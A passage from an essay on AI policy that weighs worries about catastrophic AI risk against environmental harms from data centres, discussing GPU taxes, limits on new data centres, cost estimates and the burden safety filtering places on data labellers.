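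Narayanan, who is sceptical of the probability estimates, has changed his mind about distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him saying he was wrong about both individual opinions and political coalitions. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The essay argues that any harm has been to the safety camp, because disputes over AI ethics made American politicians hostile to the word "safety". That is closer to Masley's suspicion that anger at data centres could use up attention needed for regulating powerful models. Hoes and Gilardi don't test this suspicion, because they report the effects of headlines about existential risk.

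### Measures that affect both harms

Some policies could reduce both kinds of harm. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems, and using the revenue for safety research. The tax would also discourage some of the computing that causes pollution. A limit on new data centres would restrict that computing more directly, and might give researchers and governments more time to make advanced AI safe.

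Muller forecasts that planned US data centres would cause $20.8 billion of damage a year. If that is right, a limit that stopped half of them would avoid about $104 billion of damage over a decade, before subtracting the benefits people would lose from having less AI. Lowering the risk of everyone in the US dying by 0.003 percentage points would be worth about the same. If the limit moved training to a country with weaker supervision and raised that risk by the same amount, the added risk would cancel the environmental benefit. Someone who supports a limit for the sake of the climate therefore still has to consider its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

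Measures that make data centres cleaner can conflict with measures that slow AI down. Solar panels with batteries may appeal to companies because training can start sooner. More efficient computers don't necessarily reduce electricity use, because companies now use such improvements to expand what their AI can do, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Someone worried only about pollution would welcome faster construction with clean power, but someone worried about catastrophe might prefer the delay.

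Safety work can also harm data workers, since safety filters like ChatGPT's depend on people labelling violent and sexual material. A company can limit each worker's exposure and pay for independent counselling, but this makes the filters more expensive.
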